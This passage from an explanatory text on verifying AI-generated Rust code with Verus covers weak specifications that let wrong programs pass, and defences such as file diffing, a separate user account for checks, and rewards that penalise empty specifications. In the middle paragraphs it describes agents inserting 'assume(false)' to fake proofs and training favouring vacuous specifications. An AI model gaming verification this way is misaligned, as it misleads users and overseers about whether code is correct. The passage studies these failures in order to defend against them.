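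The other 98% of the proofs may still have value because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a postcondition written directly into the code can be meaningful without referring to the specification. They object to reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, but they don't blame the original method, whose prompt included no request for a general postcondition.

Their own system requires every proof to refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Their example of how this can happen is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 has a valid proof. Some failures may have other causes, such as an incorrect hidden test or an error in the translation into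 Rust.

A proof can also be meaningless because of what it assumes. Verus accepts the statement `assume(false)`, and anything follows from a false statement. An agent that inserts it can "prove" that the queue has S without looking at the queue. Strelbytska and colleagues block this with two automatic checks. One compares the submitted file with the original task and rejects any change to the program or the theorem. The other rejects new statements that tell Verus to accept something without proof. The agent runs under a different user account from the checks, so it can't alter their results.

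These checks work when somebody else has written the specification. If the model writes it too, the trainer has to discourage empty specifications, which every program meets. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for conditions such as "ensures true". Otherwise, an empty specification that the verifier accepts could earn more reward than a serious attempt whose proof fails, and training would favour the empty one. The rule excludes obvious cases, but a weak condition such as "the result is at least zero" would still pass.

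Running the postcondition itself on examples can catch weak specifications of this kind. It should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, it should reject 0. These are finite tests again, with their usual limits, but the condition they test may be only one line long, and a person can also read it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend reporting a check of this kind, or at least a check that the proof refers to the specification, alongside the acceptance rate.

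Neither check helps with assumptions about the outside world. The proof of L for the job queue assumed that no job fails more than twice, which is false if job 58 needs a deleted file. This assumption is a safety property, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a job fails a third time, but no monitor can detect a violation of the fairness assumption.
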